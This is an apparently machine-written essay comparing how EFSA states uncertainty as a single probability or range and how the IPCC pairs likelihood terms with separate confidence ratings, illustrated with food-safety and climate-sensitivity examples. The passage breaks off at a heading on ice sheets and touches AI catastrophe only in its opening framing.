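# Stating uncertainty as one probability or as likelihood plus confidence: EFSA, the IPCC and judgements about AI catastrophe

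## EFSA's probability scale and the IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms

Two scientific bodies that advise governments have written detailed rules for stating how sure they are of their conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, uses a single-probability format. It asks its experts to express as much of their uncertainty as they can in one probability or one range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a two-scale format. Its experts rate how probable an outcome is (likelihood) separately from how well founded the finding is (confidence). Anyone who reports expert opinion on the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) faces the same choice of format, on a subject where evidence is thin and experts disagree widely.

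### The two bodies and their reasons for stating uncertainty

The IPCC, founded in 1988, has 195 member governments, which take all the major decisions. Scientists write its reports in cycles of about seven years. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a February 2026 workshop, gives figures of 664 authors and review editors for the current cycle and some 60,000 references in the last cycle's reports. The report authors decide how certain each finding is. Governments then negotiate the Summary for Policymakers line by line, so they must agree to the wording of its statements of certainty.

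EFSA takes on narrower questions, such as whether a pesticide residue or a food additive harms the people who eat it. Under European law, EFSA assesses the science, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to do after weighing the assessment against economics, law and public values. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, derive the duty to state uncertainty largely from this division of labour. An official considering a ban needs to know which answers are still possible and how probable each is to judge how far to rely on the assessment, and scientists who left this out would in effect be making part of the decision themselves.

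### Subjective probability and the well-defined question

An insurer who knows how many houses burned down in each of the last fifty years can calculate a rate from those counts. EFSA and the IPCC often have no such record for the question they are assessing, so an expert has to supply a subjective probability, which is a number that expresses a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, the shorter rulebook that EFSA published alongside the longer supporting opinion, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) explain the scale through yes/no questions. A probability of 50% means that yes and no are equally probable, and 75% means that yes is three times as probable as no. Two competent assessors may give different numbers, and one assessor may give different numbers at different times. Neither case need involve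 a mistake, since the number describes the assessor's knowledge at the time. Benford and colleagues write in the supporting opinion that there is no single "true" uncertainty.

Such a number is easily confused with a rate in a population. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a bacterium sickens more than 5% of the people who eat it. The 5% is a rate of illness, and the 80% expresses her certainty that the true rate is higher. EFSA's scale is for expressing certainty, and EFSA forbids using it for rates.

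A subjective probability must also be about something definite, so EFSA requires a well-defined question, meaning one whose true answer somebody could in principle determine without ambiguity. Assessors can test a question by naming an experiment, study or procedure that would settle it to the satisfaction of them all, even if nobody will ever carry it out. "Is this additive safe?" is not well defined, because "safe" depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is for the official to decide. A well-defined question would be "Did the mean daily intake of this additive by adults in the EU exceed 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in 2025?" Benford and colleagues tell assessors to check each word of a draft question and replace terms such as "high" or "negligible" with something measurable.

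Much of EFSA's approach depends on the idea that a well-defined conclusion in words amounts to an answer to a yes/no question. An expert can attach a probability to that answer even if the reasoning behind it involved no calculation, so assessors should still give a number when their assessment is purely verbal.

### The IPCC procedure of 2010

The IPCC has had written guidance on uncertainty since 2000, when Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote a paper to guide its Third Assessment Report. The 2005 notes for the Fourth Report attached numbers to both the likelihood and confidence scales, but the IPCC's three Working Groups followed them differently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, an annex to the later guidance, the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on cutting emissions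 used neither and described evidence and agreement in words.

In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC. It recommended that IPCC authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only with sufficient evidence, and that they stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC responded with a four-page note dated November 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which kept the five confidence terms but removed their numbers. Since then confidence in an IPCC report has been a qualitative rating, and the note tells authors that nobody should interpret it as a probability.

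A team of authors first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team rates evidence as robust when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. It rates agreement separately, as low, medium or high, and then explains both ratings in the chapter text, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account. Because groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the group discussion.

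The team uses its ratings of evidence and agreement to choose a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. The note includes a three-by-three grid whose shading darkens as evidence and agreement increase, but there is no formula, and two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings without a confidence level. It should include findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and must explain why it included them.

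Where the evidence allows, the team may also quantify the uncertainty. The likelihood scale translates probabilities into words. It includes three additional terms that the Fourth Assessment Report used in a few places and that the 2010 note permits "when appropriate".

| IPCC likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Extremely likely (extra term) | at least 95% |
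| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| More likely than not (extra term) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely (extra term) | at most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

Every range except the middle one extends to 0% or 100%. "Likely" therefore means a probability of about 66% or more, and an outcome with a probability of 97% is likely, very likely and extremely likely. Under the note, authors should also choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a reader may suspect that a team that wrote "likely" could not support a probability of at least 90%, but the definition does not guarantee it. The boundaries, including 66%, are also "fuzzy". Authors with enough information for a narrower range, such as 90–95%, or for a full probability distribution,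 should give that instead of using one of the terms.

How much IPCC authors should quantify depends on how much they know about the variable. For a poorly understood process, they report only evidence and agreement. If they can say whether a quantity will rise or fall, or can give its order of magnitude, they assign confidence where possible. If they can give a range, they should attach a likelihood to it if they can, and with more knowledge they can give up to a full probability distribution. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows, and must describe the evidence and agreement instead.

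Most findings in the two-scale format do not come with two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues expect authors in most cases to present either a level of confidence or a quantified measure of uncertainty. They also let authors give a probability without stating their confidence when that confidence is high or very high. A "very likely" on its own in an IPCC report therefore also implies high or very high confidence in the finding, which a reader who does not know the rule cannot tell.

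The rules are less clear on whether authors may combine a likelihood with confidence below "high". For the probability of an event, Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should be" high or very high. But they also let authors quantify, "when possible", a finding with robust evidence or high agreement but not both, and they set no minimum confidence for a range of values. Under the stricter IPCC annex, by the Working Group co-chairs, authors should assign a probability only when confidence is high or very high. "Likely, medium confidence" is therefore a legitimate finding on the looser reading, but on the stricter one the authors should have dropped "likely". The difference matters most for subjects with weak evidence, where the strict rule would leave the reader with no probability.

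The 2010 note is still in use, and the IPCC did not revise it for the Sixth Assessment Report. For the Seventh, the IPCC briefing of February 2026 describes confidence statements by reference to the 2010 note and reprints its grid. The briefing is good evidence of current practice, but a steering committee wrote it and the Panel has not endorsed it, so it is a poor guide to what the governments may yet decide. Drafting is well under way in any case, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first full draft on physical science for 10 August to 2 October 2026. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, describes an effort to apply the 2010 note in a new area. Michael Mastrandrea, the note's lead author, has joined that effort.

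### What EFSA borrowed and what it changed

EFSA first used the IPCC's scale and then adapted it. The earliest use that Benford and colleagues record is in EFSA's 2015 opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings, where the experts used the IPCC's likelihood terms to express uncertainty about the harm it does. EFSA then drafted guidance with a modified version of the scale, had every scientific panel and unit test the draft on at least one assessment, and revised the scale again in response. It published the final version in January 2018.

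| EFSA probability term | EFSA range | IPCC range for the matching term |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | 99–100% ("virtually certain") |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% | 0–5% |
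| Almost impossible | 0–1% | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

Besides its nine terms, the scale has two options that cover wider ranges. Experts who can say only that "yes" is more probable than "no" may use "more likely than not", which means above 50%. If experts cannot rule out any part of the scale, their range is 0–100%, and they report the question as "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown".

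The largest change from the IPCC scale is that EFSA's ranges do not overlap, except at shared boundary values. During the work on bisphenol A, and again in the trial, experts could sometimes give both a lower and an upper bound for their probability. Someone who thinks a conclusion is likely may also be sure that its probability is below 90%. EFSA's "likely" can express this because its range ends at 90%, while the IPCC's term cannot.

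The committee changed the terms at the two ends because it thought ordinary readers would take "virtually certain" and "exceptionally unlikely" to mean something stronger than 99% and 1%. An intermediate draft called the end ranges "extremely likely" and "extremely unlikely". The final version used those two terms for 95–99% and 1–5% instead, and called the end ranges "almost certain" and "almost impossible". The 95–99% and 1–5% ranges may interest officials because many sciences use 5% and 95% as conventional thresholds. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, a web page for general readers, still shows a seven-term scale on which "extremely likely" means 99–100%, as in the intermediate draft. "Extremely likely" therefore means 95–100% at the IPCC, 95–99% in EFSA's guidance and 99–100% on EFSA's website.

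EFSA also renamed the column of numbers, which the IPCC heads "Likelihood of the Outcome". Benford and colleagues called it "Approximate probability", partly because "likelihood" has a technical meaning in statistics. The version of the table in the guidance itself uses "Subjective probability range". An approximate probability is a range or bound given in place of one number. Under EFSA's definition, experts who answer 66–90% judge that their probability would fall in that interval if they took more time to specify it precisely.

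EFSA offers the terms as an aid but prefers that experts state their own probability or range if they can. Experts who use the table choose a range by its numbers, not its verbal label, and may combine neighbouring ranges if a single one would overstate what they know. Those who are unsure which to choose can start with all nine and rule out the ones they don't find credible. The report always gives the range next to the term, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)".

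EFSA did not adopt the IPCC's confidence scale. Its experts consider the quality of the evidence and how far studies agree, and may rate both in words, but they factor those ratings into the probability and do not report a separate confidence level. The two bodies therefore set different conditions for giving a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues want robust evidence or high agreement before IPCC authors quantify. Benford and colleagues cite that rule and reject it, arguing that a subjective probability can express any state of evidence and agreement as long as the question is well defined. EFSA's guidance requires only that there be at least some relevant evidence.

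EFSA and the IPCC use the word "confidence" differently, which makes their approaches harder to compare than they need be. The EFSA web page explains to the public that when a conclusion has a 90–99% probability, the experts have that much certainty, "i.e. their 'confidence'". EFSA's public language therefore uses "confidence" to mean the probability itself. The IPCC uses the word for a judgement about the basis of a finding, and does not allow its authors to turn that judgement into a probability.

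EFSA uses the term "unquantified uncertainty" for a source of uncertainty that experts identify but cannot include in their probability. They must describe it in words alongside the number, stating where in the assessment it arises, what causes it, why they could not quantify it, what they assumed about it and what research might reduce it. The probability holds only on those assumptions. Benford and colleagues say the description must not call an unquantified uncertainty minor, large, likely or negligible, because an expert who can say that much knows something about its effect and should revise the probability to account for it.

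Some EFSA conclusions carry no number. Where legislation or officials require a plain yes or no, officials and experts can agree in advance how close to 0% or 100% a probability must be to count as practical certainty. The experts then report an unqualified conclusion if they reach that level, and otherwise report that they cannot conclude. Standardised procedures, such as those used for many market approval applications, already allow for the usual uncertainties, so the experts need only check for unusual ones.

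### One finding in both formats

Suppose a fungal toxin is found in oat drinks, and officials want to know whether young children take in too much of it. The assessors turn this into a well-defined question: did the mean daily intake of the toxin by children aged one to three in the EU exceed 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2025? Three decent surveys of diets and toxin levels, all from before 2025, suggest the answer is yes, and the specialists largely agree. But at the start of 2025, producers switched to a new enzyme treatment that could raise or lower the amount of toxin, and nobody has measured the toxin level since.

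In EFSA's format the conclusion might read:

> It is likely (66–90% probability) that mean intake exceeded 2 micrograms per kilogram per day in 2025. This assumes that the new enzyme treatment left toxin levels unchanged. The assessors could not include the treatment's effect in the probability because nobody has measured it. Tests on current products would do so.

IPCC authors who took the looser view of their rules might write:

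> It is likely that mean intake exceeded 2 micrograms per kilogram per day in 2025 (medium confidence).

The chapter behind that sentence would rate the evidence as medium and the agreement as high, and would explain both ratings.

Readers of EFSA's conclusion learn that the experts see a 10–34% chance that the answer is no, provided the treatment changed nothing, and they learn how to remove that condition. They can't tell from the conclusion how much evidence went into the 66–90% range, because three surveys or thirty could have produced it. To find out, they have to read the rest of the assessment.

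The IPCC's reader learns that the probability is at least about 66%, with no upper limit given, and that the basis for the finding is middling. The word "medium" reflects both the enzyme treatment and the small number of surveys but names neither, so the reader has to open the chapter to find them. Under the stricter rule, the sentence would have been "Mean intake exceeded 2 micrograms per kilogram per day in 2025 (medium confidence)", with no probability in it. Using "likely" without a confidence level would have implied high or very high confidence.

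An official who restricts a product whenever harm is more probable than not could apply that policy to EFSA's conclusion after deciding what to assume about the treatment. The IPCC's "likely" also means a probability above 50%, but the official would have to decide whether medium confidence is a reason not to restrict the product, and the 2010 note has no rule for that.

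## The case for stating one probability

A reader who sees "likely, medium confidence" has to work out how the medium confidence should affect the probability. EFSA favours a single probability largely because it thinks the experts should work this out, since they know the evidence and most readers don't.

### What officials do with words

Officials ask EFSA questions because the answers may change what they do. Benford and colleagues reason that the uncertainty must also matter to officials, since anyone who didn't care how sure an answer was could guess it. In one example from Benford and colleagues, experts estimate exposure to a chemical at 10 and the safe dose at 20. The official needs to know the probability that the true exposure exceeds the true safe dose, and "moderate uncertainty" doesn't provide it. The official must still decide whether to restrict the chemical, and that decision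 implies a quantitative judgement about whether harm is probable enough to act on. Benford and colleagues would rather the people who have read the studies made that judgement.

Words can also hide disagreement within a panel. Two experts can agree to write "low uncertainty" when one has in mind a 2% chance of being wrong and the other 20%. They discover the disagreement only when they write down numbers, and can then ask each other the reasons for it. "Low uncertainty" also suggests that the uncertainty is too small to affect the decision, which is for the official to judge.

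Numbers also allow calculation. Suppose a conclusion holds only if three steps in the reasoning all hold, and the experts give each step a probability of 90%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the experts don't know how the steps are related, the probability must still lie between 70% (if no two steps ever fail together) and 90% (if all three always fail together). Three findings with "high confidence" allow no such calculation. Benford and colleagues say that any rule invented for combining such ratings would have no valid theoretical basis. They also cite evidence that people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads, so a panel that combines three ratings by intuition may well get the overall rating wrong.

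The complaint about vague words applies only to the IPCC's confidence scale, because its likelihood terms are defined numerically. Stating numbers also reveals a disagreement only to people who see each expert's answer. If one expert answers 66–80% and another 80–95%, and the panel publishes 66–95%, readers outside the panel can't tell that anyone disagreed. EFSA wants differences that remain after discussion to be reported, either in the uncertainty analysis or as a minority opinion, but a panel could claim that the merged range already reports them.

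### A probability for any state of evidence

Benford and colleagues cite a position from climate research against the IPCC's demand for robust evidence or high agreement before authors give a number. By their account, Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues, in *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, held that subjective probability can handle every state of evidence and agreement, provided the question is well defined. The US Climate Change Science Program commissioned that report, and its lead author, M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, remarked in a press release by the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2009), that people routinely make important decisions under comparable or greater uncertainty. The release dates from January 2009, the year before the IPCC's 2010 note, so Morgan and colleagues must have been discussing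 an earlier version of the IPCC's approach. EFSA applied their argument to the later version, but the argument doesn't depend on how the rule is worded.

The theory behind stating one probability comes from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who tied probability to choices between bets. Suppose an expert can choose between two bets. One pays €100 if an additive turns out to damage the liver at a stated dose, and the other pays €100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 in which 80 are red. If she prefers the bag, her probability of liver damage is below 80%. Her exact probability is the percentage of red balls at which she doesn't care which bet she gets. She can compare the bets with fifty studies or two, and even with poor evidence, although the quality of the evidence affects her answer. But she does need to know what would settle the bets. In Benford and colleagues' example, one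 can bet on the final score of a match but not on whether it will be a "good game".

The bets also show why these numbers have to follow the ordinary rules of probability. An expert who gave 70% to "yes" and 50% to "no" would consider €70 a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 on yes, and €50 for one that pays €100 on no. If she bought both, she would pay €120 and get back €100 whatever happened.

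In practice, EFSA doesn't use probability for "every state of evidence". Benford and colleagues concede that where there is no evidence, experts can't give a probability or reach any scientific conclusion. The betting definition gives no reason for this exception, since an expert who knew nothing could still choose between the additive and the bag. So both bodies set a minimum, but EFSA's is far lower. It requires only "some relevant evidence", and Benford and colleagues don't say how much that is.

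### Why EFSA prints no confidence rating

Readers have to infer why EFSA does not print a confidence rating beside the probability. The closest they will find to a reason is Benford and colleagues' discussion of ratings of evidence and agreement. Benford and colleagues write that more and better evidence usually makes experts surer, but not always. A new study may reveal a problem that nobody had considered, leaving experts with more evidence but less sure of the answer. Two experiments can also supply evidence of the same amount and quality but have different margins of error. Nor can readers tell from "medium evidence, high agreement" which answers are possible or how probable they are. Benford and colleagues conclude that such ratings are insufficient, and may mislead, "if used alone as measures of uncertainty".

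They illustrate the problem with an exercise that applied the IPCC's grid to a 2008 EFSA statement on melamine, an industrial chemical that had contaminated Chinese milk powder. Some of that powder might have ended up in chocolate eaten in Europe. The statement put children's worst-case intake from such chocolate at 269% of the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk. Six assessors rated the support for that figure, using a version of the grid with four levels on each side. All six rated the evidence "low to medium" and the agreement "high". Four then chose "medium to high" confidence and two chose "low to medium". The grid has no formula for turning the two ratings into a confidence level, so neither group had made a mistake. But an official who read "medium to high" would not have learned how far the real figure might be from 269%.

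Members of EFSA's working group also assessed the same estimate on a scale of plus and minus signs that stood for numerical ranges. Those who could answer thought the true figure might be anywhere from less than a tenth of the estimate to five times the estimate. Worst-case intake could then be anywhere from below 30% of the tolerable amount to about 13 times that amount. The range is very wide, but an official can see that it includes both harmless and alarming intakes. One member could give no upper figure, because the 2008 statement contained too little information about how wrong the tolerable intake might be. Both exercises were quick illustrations, and Benford and colleagues warn readers not to take them as examples of good practice. The second also produced a range with no probability.

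EFSA's objection is to confidence ratings "if used alone", so it doesn't apply to IPCC authors who write "likely, medium confidence", since they also give a probability. The argument shows that a confidence rating can't replace a probability, but it doesn't settle whether a rating would be useful alongside one. Benford and colleagues recommend rating evidence and agreement before arriving at the probability, so they evidently think the ratings are informative. When discussing the grid, they also treat confidence as the probability that a given answer is right, an interpretation the 2010 note rules out.

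A stronger reason to state only a probability is that EFSA's experts have already allowed for weak evidence in setting it. An official who read "66–90% probability, medium confidence" might lower the probability a second time for the same weakness.

### How weak evidence enters the probability

EFSA gives its experts three ways to reach an overall probability. They can make a single judgement that covers everything. They can calculate a probability from the parts of the assessment they have quantified, then adjust it by judgement for whatever the calculation left out. Or they can quantify those remaining parts too and include them in the calculation, though Benford and colleagues think this has little benefit for yes/no questions. With any of these methods, weak studies can raise or lower the probability and can also widen the range.

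Suppose an expert must judge whether a new plastic film releases, on average, more than 1 milligram of a certain softener per kilogram of cheese over 60 days at 5 °C. The measured release was above that level in each of four laboratory studies, so she starts at 90–95%. Then she notices that all four used the same measuring method, which may overestimate the release. She would keep 90–95% if the method is sound, but drop to about 66% if it isn't, because the studies would then be weak evidence and she would rely mainly on the fact that most films of this type release that much. She can't say how probable the fault is, so she answers 66–95%, which covers both "likely" and "very likely" on EFSA's scale.

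Whether the wider range matters depends on the decision. An official who restricts a film whenever the release is more likely to be above the limit than below it can act on either answer, since both ranges are entirely above 50%. An official who must be at least 90% sure could act on the first answer but not the second. Each can check whether the weakness of the studies makes a difference by comparing the range with their own threshold. They couldn't do that with "medium confidence", and I think this is the best argument for EFSA's format.

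### What a reader can't tell from a range

The same expert could have written 66–95% for different reasons. Benford and colleagues allow a range when the evidence is weak, when the question is slightly outside the experts' field, or when a range is quicker to give and sufficient for the decision. A panel may also arrive at the same range by merging the answers of experts who disagree. Benford and colleagues correctly point out that the mathematics is the same whatever the reason, but an official deciding whether to pay for new studies needs to know the reason. Another hour's work might narrow the range if the experts were saving time, but only new measurements will narrow it if the measuring method is in doubt.

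EFSA's definition of an approximate probability refers to the figure that experts would reach with more time, which fits only some of these cases. The cheese expert would not reach such a figure even with more time. EFSA does require panels to list the sources of uncertainty and document how they evaluated each one, so the explanation may appear later in the report. A sentence next to the range explaining why it is so wide would solve the problem, although the format would then include slightly more than a single probability.

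Strict Bayesians, who represent belief only by exact probabilities, would not let the expert give a range. They would press her for a probability that the measuring method is faulty. If she said one in four, and took 92% as her figure for a sound method, her overall probability would be 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 66%, or about 86%. An official with a threshold of 80% could act on that, whereas a range of 66–95% doesn't show whether the threshold is met. She would reply that she made up the "one in four" because they insisted. Benford and colleagues acknowledge the dispute without trying to settle it, and note that their ranges would be acceptable to Peter Walley and other proponents of imprecise probability, a theory that represents belief by a set of probabilities.

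### Uncertainty about the probability itself

An expert who is unsure of the answer may also be unsure of her probability, and then unsure of how unsure she is. Benford and colleagues discuss this "infinite regress" for uncertainties that a calculation has left out, and offer a practical way to end it. The expert first settles on a range for those uncertainties. She then considers whether to adjust the range for the difficulty of judging them and of combining them with the rest of the assessment. Finally, she checks for anything she has missed and ends the process there.

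The regress is harmless for exact probabilities. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 60% or 80% should bet as if it were 70%, and further doubts average out in the same way. Doubts about a range don't average out, because the 66% at the bottom of the cheese expert's range is itself a judgement, and she could keep lowering it until she reached zero. EFSA's procedure ends the regress by having her reconsider only once, so a cautious expert and a bold one may publish different ranges on the same evidence.

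### Objections from EFSA's own experts

During the public consultation and the trial of the draft guidance, people raised many other objections to putting numbers on uncertainty. Benford and colleagues answered each of them, along with some from the literature. Some of the main objections are below.

| Objection | EFSA's reply |
|---|---|
| It takes complex calculations and too much time. | Most of the methods need no complex calculation, and experts can scale them down for urgent work. |
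| It takes a lot of data. | Experts can judge any well-defined question on which they have some relevant evidence. |
| Subjective judgement is unscientific. | All science involves judgement, including the analysis of good data. |
| Experts are prone to psychological biases. | EFSA uses methods of questioning experts that aim to counter those biases. |
| The numbers are too precise. | Experts who feel this should adjust them. |
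| Nobody can give the probability that a model is correct. | No model is entirely correct. Experts should judge how far its result may be from the real value. |
| Cautious assumptions already take care of uncertainty. | Somebody still has to judge how probable it is that an assumption holds, and whether that is good enough. Only the first judgement is scientific. |
| Different experts will give different answers. | They will do so in words too, and numbers bring the differences into the open. |

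The replies on precision and bias are the least convincing. An overconfident expert does not feel that her numbers are too precise, so she has no reason to adjust them. As for bias, Benford and colleagues note that EFSA's detailed 2014 guidance on questioning experts did not cover yes/no questions or approximate probabilities. The single-probability format depends most on those judgements, and in 2018 Benford and colleagues could only recommend that EFSA write the missing guidance.

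Their own marks for the methods point to the same gap. On a scale from A to E, formal and semi-formal questioning of experts get an A for the meaning of the result, because the result consists of possible answers and their probabilities. Rating scales and grids get an E. For theoretical basis, however, formal questioning gets a C, semi-formal questioning a D, and ordinary group discussion an E, the same as the rating scales. So a reader can know exactly what "80%" means and still have little assurance that the panel reached it by a sound method.

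### Uncertainty that experts cannot quantify

A more basic objection is that some uncertainty has no probability. Benford and colleagues associate this objection with Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, and trace it to the economist Frank Knight. On this view, "risk" is the part of what we don't know that people can quantify, and "uncertainty" is by definition the part they can't. Stirling distinguishes four conditions (risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance) according to how well people understand the possible outcomes and their probabilities. He recommends different methods for each, some of which involve the public or weigh values as well as science.

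EFSA's first reply is that Knight himself was willing to use the term "subjective probability" for what he called uncertainty. This is a point about terminology and will not persuade someone who doubts that such numbers are useful. The second reply is stronger. An expert can bet that the film releases more than 1 milligram without having a complete list of what might happen, which critics say is needed to assign probabilities. The expert only has to know what would count as winning, because every other outcome counts as losing, including those nobody has thought of. Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to give too little probability to alternatives they have grouped together in this way.

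They also argue that Stirling's conditions apply to individual sources of uncertainty, and that most assessments contain a mixture of conditions. Experts should therefore try to quantify everything, partly to find out what they can't. Public deliberation and weighing values are outside EFSA's remit, so EFSA reports what it could not quantify and leaves officials to decide whether to take it to a wider forum. Benford and colleagues maintain that a probability is possible in principle for any well-defined question, but they concede the central point, that in practice an expert may be unable to give one.

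That concession makes the stated probability less useful to officials. In the oat drinks example, the 66–90% probability of excess intake held only if the new enzyme treatment had left toxin levels unchanged, but an official wants the probability without that assumption. It equals the probability that the assumption holds times 66–90%, plus the probability that it fails times the unknown probability of excess intake in that case. If the assessors can say nothing about the treatment, the total could be anything from 0% to 100%. If they could say that the assumption is at least 80% probable, the total would lie between 53% (0.8 × 66%) and 92% (0.8 × 90% + 20%). Even a rough judgement about the treatment would help the official a great deal, which explains why EFSA presses its experts so hard to include everything they can.

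EFSA's 2008 statement on melamine is a real example of this. EFSA reported that children in a high-exposure scenario would exceed the tolerable intake, and that nobody knew whether the scenario could occur in Europe. Benford and colleagues praise the statement for its openness. They also tell assessors to consider whether a conclusion that depends on such an assumption is suitable as advice, or whether to report that no conclusion can be reached.

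When the assessors do offer it, the official has to decide how seriously to take the assumption. EFSA did not want officials to make that kind of judgement, and Benford and colleagues admit that assessors would generally be better at making it. Officials also have to make a judgement about "unknown unknowns", the sources of uncertainty that nobody has identified. No probability can include them, so Benford and colleagues advise officials to bear them in mind, and suggest that they might treat a novel issue differently from one with a long history of research. To follow that advice, an official has to know how much research supports the probability, and EFSA's format does not put that information next to the number.

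## The case for stating confidence separately

The IPCC's confidence rating gives officials a rough idea of how much research a finding is based on. People argued that officials should be given this information decades before EFSA or the IPCC existed.

### Equal probabilities on unequal evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes made this case in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The probability of a conclusion, he wrote, depends on the balance between the evidence for it and the evidence against it. He treated the total amount of relevant evidence separately and called it the "weight" of the argument. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In his example, one urn is known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls. The proportions in a second urn are unknown, and each ball in it is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a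 white ball is 50% for both urns, but that figure has more weight for the first.

The difference shows up when new evidence arrives. Suppose an importer asks two experts for the probability that a farm's next batch of pepper contains salmonella, and both say 10%. One is a newcomer who knows little about the farm, and the other is a veteran who has tested its pepper for years. Neither knows the farm's long-run contamination rate, so each spreads their belief over the possible rates. The newcomer's beliefs follow a curve that statisticians call Beta(1,9), as if she had seen one contaminated batch and nine clean ones. The veteran's follow Beta(100,900), as if he had seen 100 contaminated batches and 900 clean ones. Each expert's probability for the next batch is the number of contaminated batches divided by the total, so it is 1/10 for her and 100/1,000 for him. But she is 90% sure that the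 long-run rate is between about 0.6% and 28%, while he is 90% sure that it is between about 8.5% and 11.6%.

Suppose the next batch does contain salmonella. Each expert adds one contaminated batch to their count. The newcomer's probability for the following batch rises to 2/11, or about 18%, and the veteran's to 101/1,001, or about 10.1%. Both had told the importer "10%", so the importer could not have known that a single bad batch would almost double the newcomer's figure.

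Keynes denied that a probability with greater weight is more likely to be right. A probability measures how far particular evidence supports a conclusion, and the newcomer's 10% is as accurate for her evidence as the veteran's is for his. The IPCC's rule against interpreting confidence as a probability fits this view.

Weight also differs from the width of a range. The veteran's range of rates is narrower than the newcomer's. Keynes accepted that more evidence usually narrows the range, but he gave an example in which it doesn't. Suppose a quantity is one of the whole numbers from 5 to 9, and is most probably near 5. Evidence that rules out 6 and 7 adds weight, but the remaining numbers (5, 8 and 9) may be more spread out than before.

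### Climate sensitivity from 1990 to 2021

Something similar happened with estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC put it at 1.5–4.5 °C in its First, Second and Third Assessment Reports (1990, 1995 and 2001). The Fourth (2007) raised the lower end to 2 °C, and the Fifth (2013) moved it back to 1.5 °C.

*Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) uses this history to argue for confidence ratings. The research behind the range grew greatly between 1990 and 2013, but anyone comparing only the ranges would have thought scientists had learned nothing. A confidence rating can show that growth, and the 2013 report gave its range with high confidence. The IPCC later published a chart listing the lines of evidence considered for each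 successive estimate, which shows the growth in more detail than a rating could.

The comparison is slightly inexact, because the first two reports came out before the IPCC had any written guidance on uncertainty. The temperatures match, but in 1990 the IPCC had not yet defined "likely" as a probability of at least 66%.

The Sixth Assessment Report finally narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity. Its *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) gave a likely range of 2.5–4 °C with high confidence, half as wide as in 2013, and a best estimate of 3 °C, which the 2013 report had not provided. The very likely range was 2–5 °C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. This difference in confidence shows that the case against a sensitivity above 5 °C is weaker than the case against one below 2 °C, which a single "90–100% probability"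 for the whole range would not have shown. EFSA's experts could have conveyed some of this by giving a separate probability range for each limit, wider for the upper one.

### Why the IPCC withholds probabilities

The 2010 note by Mastrandrea and colleagues tells IPCC authors not to give a likelihood at all where evidence is limited and agreement is low. EFSA rejects this threshold. If the IPCC only wanted readers to know how strong the evidence was, its authors could attach a confidence level to every probability. The note consists mostly of rules, so readers have to piece together the reasons from remarks in different paragraphs.

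One reason to state confidence separately is that a likelihood on its own implies at least high confidence, so authors who wrote "unlikely" from two weak studies would be presenting a guess as a well-founded finding. Another is that experts tend to underestimate "structural uncertainty", which comes from incomplete understanding or competing theories of how something works. An expert with the wrong theory may give a precise probability that is badly wrong, and this is most likely to happen where people understand the processes least.

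The note bans using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance because readers couldn't tell from the phrase whether the authors had good evidence for a probability near 50% or no idea at all. Keynes's urns illustrate the same problem.

These are better reasons for stating confidence than for withholding the probability. Authors could prevent the first mistake by writing "unlikely, low confidence". Structural uncertainty is a reason to give a wider range. Without any figure, readers have to guess the probability. The case for withholding it is stronger when authors expect people to repeat the number without the confidence rating.

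Mastrandrea and colleagues also explain why low-confidence findings on matters of major concern still belong in a report. Risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if its effects are very large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. They encourage authors to report such outcomes with numbers where possible and in words otherwise. They suggest rating a cause and its effect separately. For example, scientists may be very sure what would happen to coasts if an ice sheet broke up, but have little idea whether it will break up.

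### Ice sheets and extreme sea-level rise

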